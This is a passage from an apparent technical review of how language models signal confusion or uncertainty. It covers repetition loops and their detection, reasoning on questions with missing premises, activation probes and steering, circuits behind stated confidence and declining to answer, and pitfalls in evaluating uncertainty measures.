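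This can make an average over the whole trace misleading. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, gets stuck, and writes another 8,000 with an average of 0.01. The average for the whole trace is 0.09, so the model looks much more certain than it did before it got stuck.

Other signs of confusion may be unavailable when a model loops until it reaches its length limit, because it gives no final answer to compare with other samples and no stated confidence in that answer. Leaving out unfinished responses would remove these cases from the data.

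The sampling method can make a loop permanent. Suppose a model repeats a ten-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 99%. The chance of another full copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but the chance of 20 more copies is only 13%, so the model will probably leave the loop. However, many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 90%. If every token in the loop has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only one kept at its step, and the model cannot leave the loop.

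Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested this on 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by giving them up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short text. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the models had no possible exit from the loop during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the texts. Without top-p, an exit always remained. How long a loop lasts is therefore a poor measure of how confused the model was when the loop began.

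### Predicting a loop

Since the model repeats ideas before it repeats words, a warning might be possible while entropy is still high. Duan and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the activations of sentences in loops from those of other sentences. For each new sentence $i$, the probe produces a score $x_i$, which is higher if the activations look more like those in a loop. A single high score means little, so they used the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which adds up deviations over time:

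$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in traces that don't loop. The total grows if the scores stay above $r$ and shrinks towards 0 if they fall below it. The test gives a warning once the total has been above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

Suppose $r = -1$, the threshold is 4 and the required run is three sentences. If five sentences score −2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, the totals are 0, 2, 5, 7 and 9. The last three totals are above 4, so the warning comes at the fifth sentence.

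Across eight models, the test detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of traces without loops. Duan and colleagues call this rate low, but half of their test cases were loops, and loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If 40 of 1,000 traces looped, a test that detects 75% of loops and has a 30% false alarm rate would give 30 correct warnings and 288 false ones.

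The false alarm rate is also surprising, because Duan and colleagues set each threshold above the highest total they had seen in 50 normal traces. Some false alarms may come from traces in which the model reasoned in circles for a while and then recovered. Because only repeated text counted as a loop, a warning could be counted as false even if the model had been stuck.

Duan and colleagues also tried to stop loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning in 88% of cases when they inserted the instruction after an early warning, and in 80% when they waited until the text had started to repeat. They measured only whether the model finished, not whether its answers were right.

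### Causes other than confusion

Low temperature makes loops more common without changing the model's knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of LoopBench at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Most of this drop came from statement loops, which fell from 61% to 4%. The three settings also differed in how many candidate tokens they allowed. Higher temperature did not always help, and numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 20% to 39% between the lowest and highest settings.

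Pipis and colleagues found more loops in smaller models and in distilled ones, which learn from the reasoning traces of another model. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from, looped in only 4%. The small model also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation. In their results, loop rates fell from 62% to 50% as the distilled DeepSeek-Qwen models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but stayed at about 30% in Qwen3 models of similar sizes. Size probably matters in some model families and not in others.

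One mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose does involve uncertainty. Suppose that in the training traces, the right next step follows 70% of the time and a return to the start follows 30%. If a model can't tell which of five steps is right, it will divide the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Returning to the start still has 30%, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Entropy here is high, at 1.74 nats, so the model's uncertainty would be visible before the repetition hides it.

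Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model they trained to find paths through a simple network of points. They also describe a similar pattern in a real trace, where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating a fact about a word puzzle, but QwQ-32B made progress when it took over from the same point.

In another version of the path task, all the branches were equally good first choices, and the model only had to keep trying until it found the right one. It had learned this almost perfectly, but it gave certain branches slightly higher probabilities, even on later visits. With greedy decoding, it kept repeating those branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling. This loop came from the decoding method and a tiny error in the probabilities, so calling the model confused would be misleading.

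Repetition in the training text can contribute too. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and in a model's output. The output format also matters. When Chen and Wang asked for ordinary prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of responses. When they asked for structured output, such as data records, Qwen looped in 21% of responses and Llama in 16%. When a model writes many similar records in a row, the text it is continuing is already repetitive.

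### Loops in newer models

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's four Gemma 4 models on requests for long lists of facts. In one set of 384 responses, 12% contained a loop. All the loops came from requests for constellations, Pokémon or the episodes of two television series, and none from requests for US states or chemical elements. There are more elements than constellations, so the length of the list can't be the only cause.

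When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. A program can easily detect this kind of repetition. But the two largest models sometimes wrote thousands of tokens about a single fact, such as the title of one episode, including variations on "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". Lazaridis and colleagues call this "doom looping", and their detector missed it whenever the wording kept changing. Other researchers also use the term for plain repetition.

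Lazaridis and colleagues then changed a small number of components in each model to suppress the loops. Repeated text became less common, but with a longer length limit, a larger share of the two largest models' remaining failures involved endless self-correction. The researchers suggest that the models lacked the facts they needed to recall, but did not establish this.

An experiment with Qwen3.5-4B also shows that a model can be stuck without detectable loops. The model's responses to 400 prompts included 181 that looped. After training against repetition, it had no detectable loops on the same prompts, but 113 of those 181 cases still ran to the length limit. A low loop rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can finish its reasoning.

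Loop rates from different studies are hard to compare. A second detector found loops in only 74 of the same 400 responses, and Lazaridis and colleagues had looked for the kind of prompts that caused loops. Developers still treat the problem as serious. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes a training stage to counter loops in all six models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. One reason it gives is that a single loop can stall an entire task when a model works as an agent.

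### Questions with a missing premise

A model can also reason in circles when a question is unanswerable. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K word problems. A good response would point out the gap or ask for the missing number. The table compares average response lengths for the complete and incomplete problems, and shows how often each model identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for more information.

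| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, but all except o1 identified the gap less often than GPT-4o. When Fan and colleagues asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

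On the incomplete problems, DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" 45 times per response, and four times on the complete ones. After adjusting for length, the rate was still about four times as high. The similarity between steps was a much weaker sign. In another model, s1.1-32B, it averaged 0.50 on incomplete problems and 0.45 on complete ones.

In 95.5% of these traces, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the problem might be unsolvable, on average at the second step. It then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and tried assumptions, and usually gave an answer anyway. Fan and colleagues conclude that such models recognise the gap but don't act on it. The conclusion would be stronger if they had also reported how often the models express this doubt about complete problems, because a model that expresses it about most problems hasn't really detected the gap.

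*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) treats the step from noticing that information is missing to declining to answer as a separate problem. Training seems to affect this step. After Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, it wrote longer responses to word problems and declined the incomplete ones less often. A long, circular trace can therefore be partly a habit learned from examples. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models decline underspecified tasks more often when training rewards them for reasoning efficiently.

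## Is there an internal state behind these signals?

Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between answers are all outputs. Each is a valid sign of confusion only if something inside the network differs when the model is confused and that difference affects the output. To be interchangeable, the signs would also have to depend on the same internal state. Otherwise a model could be confused in a way that lowers its stated confidence but leaves its repeated answers unchanged.

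Liang and colleagues give an example in which a model produces the same wrong answer to a mathematics question each time it is sampled, so semantic entropy is low, but its activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. How much this example shows depends on what that direction represents.

### Reading activations with a probe

For every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which later layers use. These are the activations. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

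$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For example, with two activations of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and $b = 0$, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a common procedure, which pairs each question with a right answer and a wrong one, preferably one that the model itself generated. The researchers run each pair through the model, record the activations at the last token, and train a separate probe for every layer. They choose the layer with the highest AUROC on a second set of questions and report results on a third. The separate sets matter because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise its training examples.

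A probe can also predict a model's accuracy before the model answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then trained probes to predict how often a model would be right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

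### Confident errors under misleading context

The "Oliver Trump" example came from Zhou and colleagues' larger study of misleading text. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered questions 15 times each with no passage, with the accurate passage and with the false one.

The models answered some questions mostly correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with the false passage. On these questions, their measured uncertainty stayed low or fell when the passage was included, even though it contradicted answers they could evidently give.

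The researchers plotted the average uncertainty of the most certain tokens in each response, so they could have missed doubt about a single decisive word. Their measure also depends on the size of the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would lower the measured uncertainty without changing any probability.

Zhou and colleagues then compared probes with three direct signals: the average log-probability of the tokens, the model's judgment of whether its answer was true, and a score that combines two uncertainty measures. For each case, the table gives the AUROC of the best direct signal and of a probe that used activations averaged over several tokens.

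| Model | TruthfulQA: direct | TruthfulQA: probe | TriviaQA: direct | TriviaQA: probe | Mathematics: direct | Mathematics: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.597 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.664 | 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.790 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.791 | 0.786 |

The probe did better in six of the nine comparisons. Its largest gains were on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, but for Gemma it did worse than a direct signal on the same questions.

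Zhou and colleagues say that their probes capture the changes caused by misleading context. However, the comparison between the probes and the direct signals used three ordinary question sets, without the false passages. It shows that activations often contain more information about errors than the direct signals do, but not that a probe would have flagged "Oliver Trump".

### What else a probe might learn

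A probe trained on correctness learns whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. As with stated confidence, some of its success may come from recognising the kinds of question a model usually gets wrong, without detecting any doubt in the model.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. If so, a myth the model learned thoroughly would look much like a fact internally. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers the question in its title with "Mostly Not".

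The design of the training set can deal with part of the problem. In the *LUMOS* procedure, every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the probe can't use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. But the wrong answers usually come from the model itself, so if the right ones come from an answer key, the probe might learn to recognise the model's wording instead of correctness.

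Another approach is to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the question. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), such a classifier was slightly better than the probe at predicting which TriviaQA questions a model would answer correctly, but the probe did better on other sets of factual questions. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the model's competence that isn't in the question's wording.

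The same probe was close to chance on the GSM8K word problems. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found more generally that probes trained on one task transfer poorly to others, and that training on a wider mixture of tasks doesn't solve this. Not knowing a date and making a slip in a calculation are arguably different conditions, and a probe applied only to the question is unlikely to predict the slip. This is a reasonable defense of probes, but it weakens the idea that they all detect one general state of uncertainty.

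### Testing causes with activation steering

Even a very accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Activation steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually take the average activations in high-confidence cases, subtract the average in low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference:

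$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the difference and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a positive $\alpha$ raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it, $v$ probably affects what the model reports. A random direction of the same size is a useful control, since any large change might disrupt the output.

Miao and Ungar built their directions by comparing activations for the same question under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, so differences in question difficulty could not create the directions. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MMLU was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% with the strongest negative steering and 88.3% with the strongest positive.

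A direction built only from mathematics problems also changed the model's stated confidence on MMLU, which ranged from 3.6% to 76.2%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where stated confidence ranged from 58.3% to 68.8%. So in at least some models, stated confidence has an internal cause that extends beyond one subject. But the prompts varied how confident the model was told to be, so the direction may represent a confident manner rather than a judgment about the answer.

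### How a model computes the confidence it states

When a model states 95% confidence in an answer, it could be working out the number at that moment or retrieving an assessment it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests both possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then an instruction to rate its confidence. The model computes its activations at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break could not depend on the instruction.

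Steering at the line break still changed the later rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it when it writes the rating.

The researchers checked this by replacing the activations for the whole answer with averages from other questions, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break recovered part of the stated confidence. They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. This lowered stated confidence more than copying activations between two high-confidence questions did. The high-confidence question and its answer stayed the same,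 but the copied activations may have carried information about the other question's difficulty.

When the researchers blocked the last token before the rating from attending directly to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, but this effect appeared only with a shortened prompt. In the original prompt, the information may have traveled through the more than 100 tokens between the line break and the last token.

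Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, not just how easily it produced the answer. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the activations because they contain thousands of numbers, while the token probabilities were reduced to six summaries. Probes could also predict stated confidence from activations at positions where steering had no effect, so a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information.

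In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers then trained a probe on the line-break activations to predict Gemma's verdicts, not whether the answers were right.

Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones the model would reject. Stated confidence reached 0.737, and token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481). Because these answers were all wrong, the result partly answers the objection that probes only learn correctness. It doesn't show whether the probe detected doubt about the particular answer or an impression that the question was hard.

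The model could also revise its answers, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it changed a wrong answer, a probe modestly predicted whether the new one would be right (AUROC 0.614), while the output signals did no better than chance. The activations may therefore contain some information about whether an error comes from lacking knowledge or failing to retrieve it.

### Does internal confidence affect whether a model answers?

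If a confidence signal affects a model's behavior, changing the signal should also change how often the model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options, then the same questions with a fifth option for declining. In four models, including GPT-4o, confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions the models would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, question difficulty added little to the prediction once the researchers accounted for confidence.

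For the causal test, they built a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and fell to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the model was attempting more questions it was unsure about.

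It is less clear that the researchers steered confidence. They derived the direction from questions sorted by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining (option 5), so it might simply make the model more or less likely to choose option 5. They report that about 67% of the effect came from moving probability between option 5 and the real answers. But with greedy decoding, the model declines exactly when option 5 is the most probable choice, so this is close to a restatement of the result.

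### The default "can't answer" circuit

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't recognise what the question is about. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this works in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definite record of such a person. "Can't answer" features supported this reply. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them.

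When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named a sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, such interventions made the model claim "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess.

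The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. Apparently the familiar name was enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not supply a suitable paper. This circuit can therefore let the model confidently invent an answer when a person's name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact.

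The circuit is probably only part of the explanation. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Research on other models supports the role of familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of features. They found one feature that responded to familiar names and another that responded to unfamiliar ones, across films, songs, cities and basketball players. The feature for unfamiliar names responded to the invented film title *20 Angry Men*, for example, but not to *12 Angry Men*.

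Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It had previously made up answers to many of them. Strengthening the feature could also make the model decline a question about the basketball player LeBron James. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues found other features that seemed to represent uncertainty and helped to predict wrong answers, so recognising a name and being unsure of an answer may involve different features.

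Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, during training, features related to uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active on tasks that test whether the model is honest about not knowing an answer. This is weak evidence of an internal state of doubt, because writing about uncertainty could also activate these features. The card reports no test of whether they caused the more honest answers.

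### One state or several?

One interpretation is that a model has a single internal level of confidence, which its outputs reflect imperfectly. In the experiment on declining, stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, but this doesn't rule that interpretation out. If each measure had a correlation of 0.6 with the same internal variable and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between them would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

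Kumaran and colleagues also found that each measure helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. They see this as a sign of a richer internal representation with partly separate components. But two imperfect measures of a single internal state would give the same result, just as two imperfect thermometers in one room would each add information about its temperature.

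Miao and Ungar offer more direct evidence for separate processes. They compared the direction that predicted accuracy with the direction that predicted stated confidence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state.

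Perpendicular probes can still measure the same thing. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second would have a similarity of 0, but their scores would match perfectly. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations in high and low cases, the similarity was as high as 0.26 if the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. A single variable does not easily explain this reversal, although the change of prompt may have altered the activations in other ways.

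They then used the separation to improve calibration. Their system reads the probe's estimate of accuracy and steers the model's stated confidence to match it, which reduced calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its previous level. This shows that the activations can contain useful information that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

Steering just before the answer had different effects in two studies, which is another reason to suspect more than one process. In the study of stated confidence, steering at the last token before the answer didn't affect the rating. In the study of declining, steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an option, strongly affected whether it declined. This suggests that a model's choice to answer and its later rating of that answer can depend on different activations, but it isn't decisive, because the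 tasks were different and declining was itself one of the possible answers.

These signals therefore seem more likely to come from several loosely linked processes than from a single internal state. A model can recognize a name, favor one answer over another, and assess an answer it has finished, and these processes may give conflicting results. The features active during answer thrashing and the near-zero entropy of a looping model also fit several processes better than one general level of confusion.

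An internal state can also affect a model's behavior while barely predicting whether its answers are right. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The activations also helped predict whether the model declined to answer, so testing them only against correctness would have missed their connection to its behavior.

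None of these experiments created the different kinds of confusion separately. A stronger test would give the same model a question about a fact it doesn't know, a question with two competing answers, an ambiguous question and a misleading instruction, then steer the model along one internal direction to see which signs change in each case.

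## How well are the signals tested, and does combining them help?

The standard test of an uncertainty signal is whether it predicts which answers a grader will mark wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls this "misclassification prediction". A signal scores well on this test if it predicts errors, whether or not the model was unsure when it made them.

### Why a perfect detector of guessing would fail the test

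Suppose a model knows the answers to some multiple-choice questions and picks at random on the rest, and a signal identifies every guess. Some guesses will be right by luck, and the signal can't tell these from the wrong ones. Althoubi calculates the highest AUROC that such a signal could reach. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and a random guess is right with probability $c$, the share of questions it knows is

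$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, which the signal ranks above all the wrong answers. The second term is half the share of right answers that were lucky guesses, because these tie with the wrong answers.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, with four options each. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect detector of guessing would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.735 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between the model's repeated answers scored 0.605, which is a better result against a ceiling of 0.735 than against 1. This ceiling is only a rough guide, because real models have partial knowledge and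 misconceptions.

Liang and colleagues list three targets besides correctness that signals could be tested against: whether the documents in the prompt support the answer, whether the question lacks necessary information, and whether the model's uncertainty signals agree with each other. The second is closer to confusion than correctness is. The third could mislead, because signals that share a flaw may agree.

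### When the grader and the signal share a bias

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of grading error. Random errors push every signal's AUROC towards 0.5 without favoring any signal. But if something affects both the grader's errors and the signal, the signal's AUROC rises because the signal predicts the grader's mistakes.

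Answer length can make a signal look better at detecting errors than it is. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the full reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, it counts as wrong. The longer answer also has a lower total probability, so total probability seems to have detected an error, although both answers are right.

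Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders, using eight signals, four models and four sets of questions. Answer length did about as well as many established signals when the graders compared wording, but it came last when the grader was a language model. Four people marked each of 450 answers, and the graders based on language models agreed with them most.

If the language model that grades the answers also helps to compute the signal, for instance by deciding which answers have the same meaning, one misunderstanding can affect both the grade and the signal. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that language model graders may give different verdicts on the same answer, and shows that a researcher can improve a chosen method's ranking by picking a favorable grader.

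### Correcting for answer length

Averaging a signal over tokens doesn't completely remove the effect of output length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several signals change with output length in translation, summarization and mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, longer outputs generally looked more uncertain by total probability but less uncertain by perplexity and average token entropy. Translation quality depended little on length, so the trends were mostly spurious, at least in that task.

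Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. Suppose a 40-token output has an uncertainty of 12 where the line predicts 10, and a 100-token output has 21 where it predicts 25. The corrected scores are 2 and −4, so the longer output now counts as more certain. In tasks where longer outputs really are worse, such as mathematics, the method adds that trend back, which requires some graded examples.

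On translation, by one measure of quality, the length correction raised the prediction rejection ratio by an average of 0.09 for total probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for token entropy. The ratio hardly changed for a signal based on the similarity of repeated outputs. Vashurin and colleagues doubt that a straight-line correction is enough for dialogue or multi-step reasoning. If a reasoning model writes more because it is unsure, removing the effect of length also removes part of what the signal should measure.

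### Trace length as a signal

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treat a longer reasoning trace as a sign of lower certainty. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on ten datasets with three prompts. On average, trace length predicted errors nearly as well as stated confidence, with an AUROC within two or three points out of 100. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of the 120 cases. Length was a much weaker signal in the models from which these four were trained.

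Three explanations seemed possible to them:

- **Difficulty.** Hard problems need more steps and also lead to more mistakes. But when Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, length still predicted errors within each level. The levels came from GPT-4o's ratings, so some differences in difficulty probably remained.
- **The training algorithm.** GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides the penalty for a wrong response by its length, which may teach models to make wrong responses longer. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with it and to 0.591 without it, so the division isn't necessary for the effect, though both gains were small.
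- **"Forking" tokens.** These are tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's entropy is high on average. In OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Devic and colleagues consider these tokens a key part of the explanation.

The last explanation could also be reversed, with length explaining the counts. Althoubi counted hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.807. After removing the part that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance. On this evidence, the hedges gave no useful information beyond length. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which also controlled for length, found that hedges were denser in wrong answers in one of two tasks, so this conclusion may not always hold.

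Althoubi also disputes that reasoning training makes length informative. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four others, and the highest value was for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi instead attributes length's usefulness to the answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where solutions vary widely in length, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

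Question format can't be the whole explanation. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions were mathematical, so the comparison doesn't separate format from subject. Devic and colleagues also used open-ended trivia questions, and on two of those datasets length had an AUROC of only 0.538 and 0.434 in Qwen2.5-7B before they trained it. Length more likely works as a signal when the task makes the model write out its work. Most models do this on mathematics, but they may need reasoning training to do it on trivia.

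Even where length works on average, it is a rough guide to a single answer. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the dataset, although the two groups overlapped substantially. Length also transfers poorly across datasets. In all eight models Althoubi tested, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other datasets than on MATH-500.

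### Combining token probabilities with disagreement

The main argument for combining token probabilities and disagreement is that they can miss different errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven datasets with Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, usually sampling ten responses per question. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations had responses that were all grouped as having the same meaning, which makes their semantic entropy zero.

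Some of these errors were probably not self-consistent. The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts designed to contain similar names and figures. Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's content, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have almost the same embedding. On GPT-5.4's summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, but a version that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.750, so the responses must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

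To catch the missed errors, Pawar and colleagues computed a token score, which adds the average token entropy of the responses to the variation in their average log-probability. Among questions with a single meaning group, the median score was higher for hallucinations on six of the seven datasets. However, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations scored below the median for questions without hallucinations. A random score would put about half of them below it, so the token score did not help on the worst dataset.

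They also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal, using labeled examples from the same dataset. The table gives the AUROC of four methods for GPT-5.4, including one of the three versions of the combined classifier.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Degrees of similarity | Token score | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
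| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

For this model, the combined classifier beat the token score on only two datasets, but it did better with the other models. Across all 26 combinations of model and dataset, one of its versions came first or tied for first in 11, and its best version was within 0.05 of the leader in 20. The classifier had more chances to win because it had three versions, while the token score had one. On every dataset, the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

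Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that existing measures, even when combined, failed to separate uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge.

### From short questions to long tasks

The standard test compares responses that contain hallucinations with responses that don't, which can make it unusable for longer work. In the long-document test, each response answered five questions about a document, one of which could not be answered from the document, and the whole response received a single label. All 30 of Llama 3.3 70B's responses contained a hallucination, so its AUROC could not be computed.

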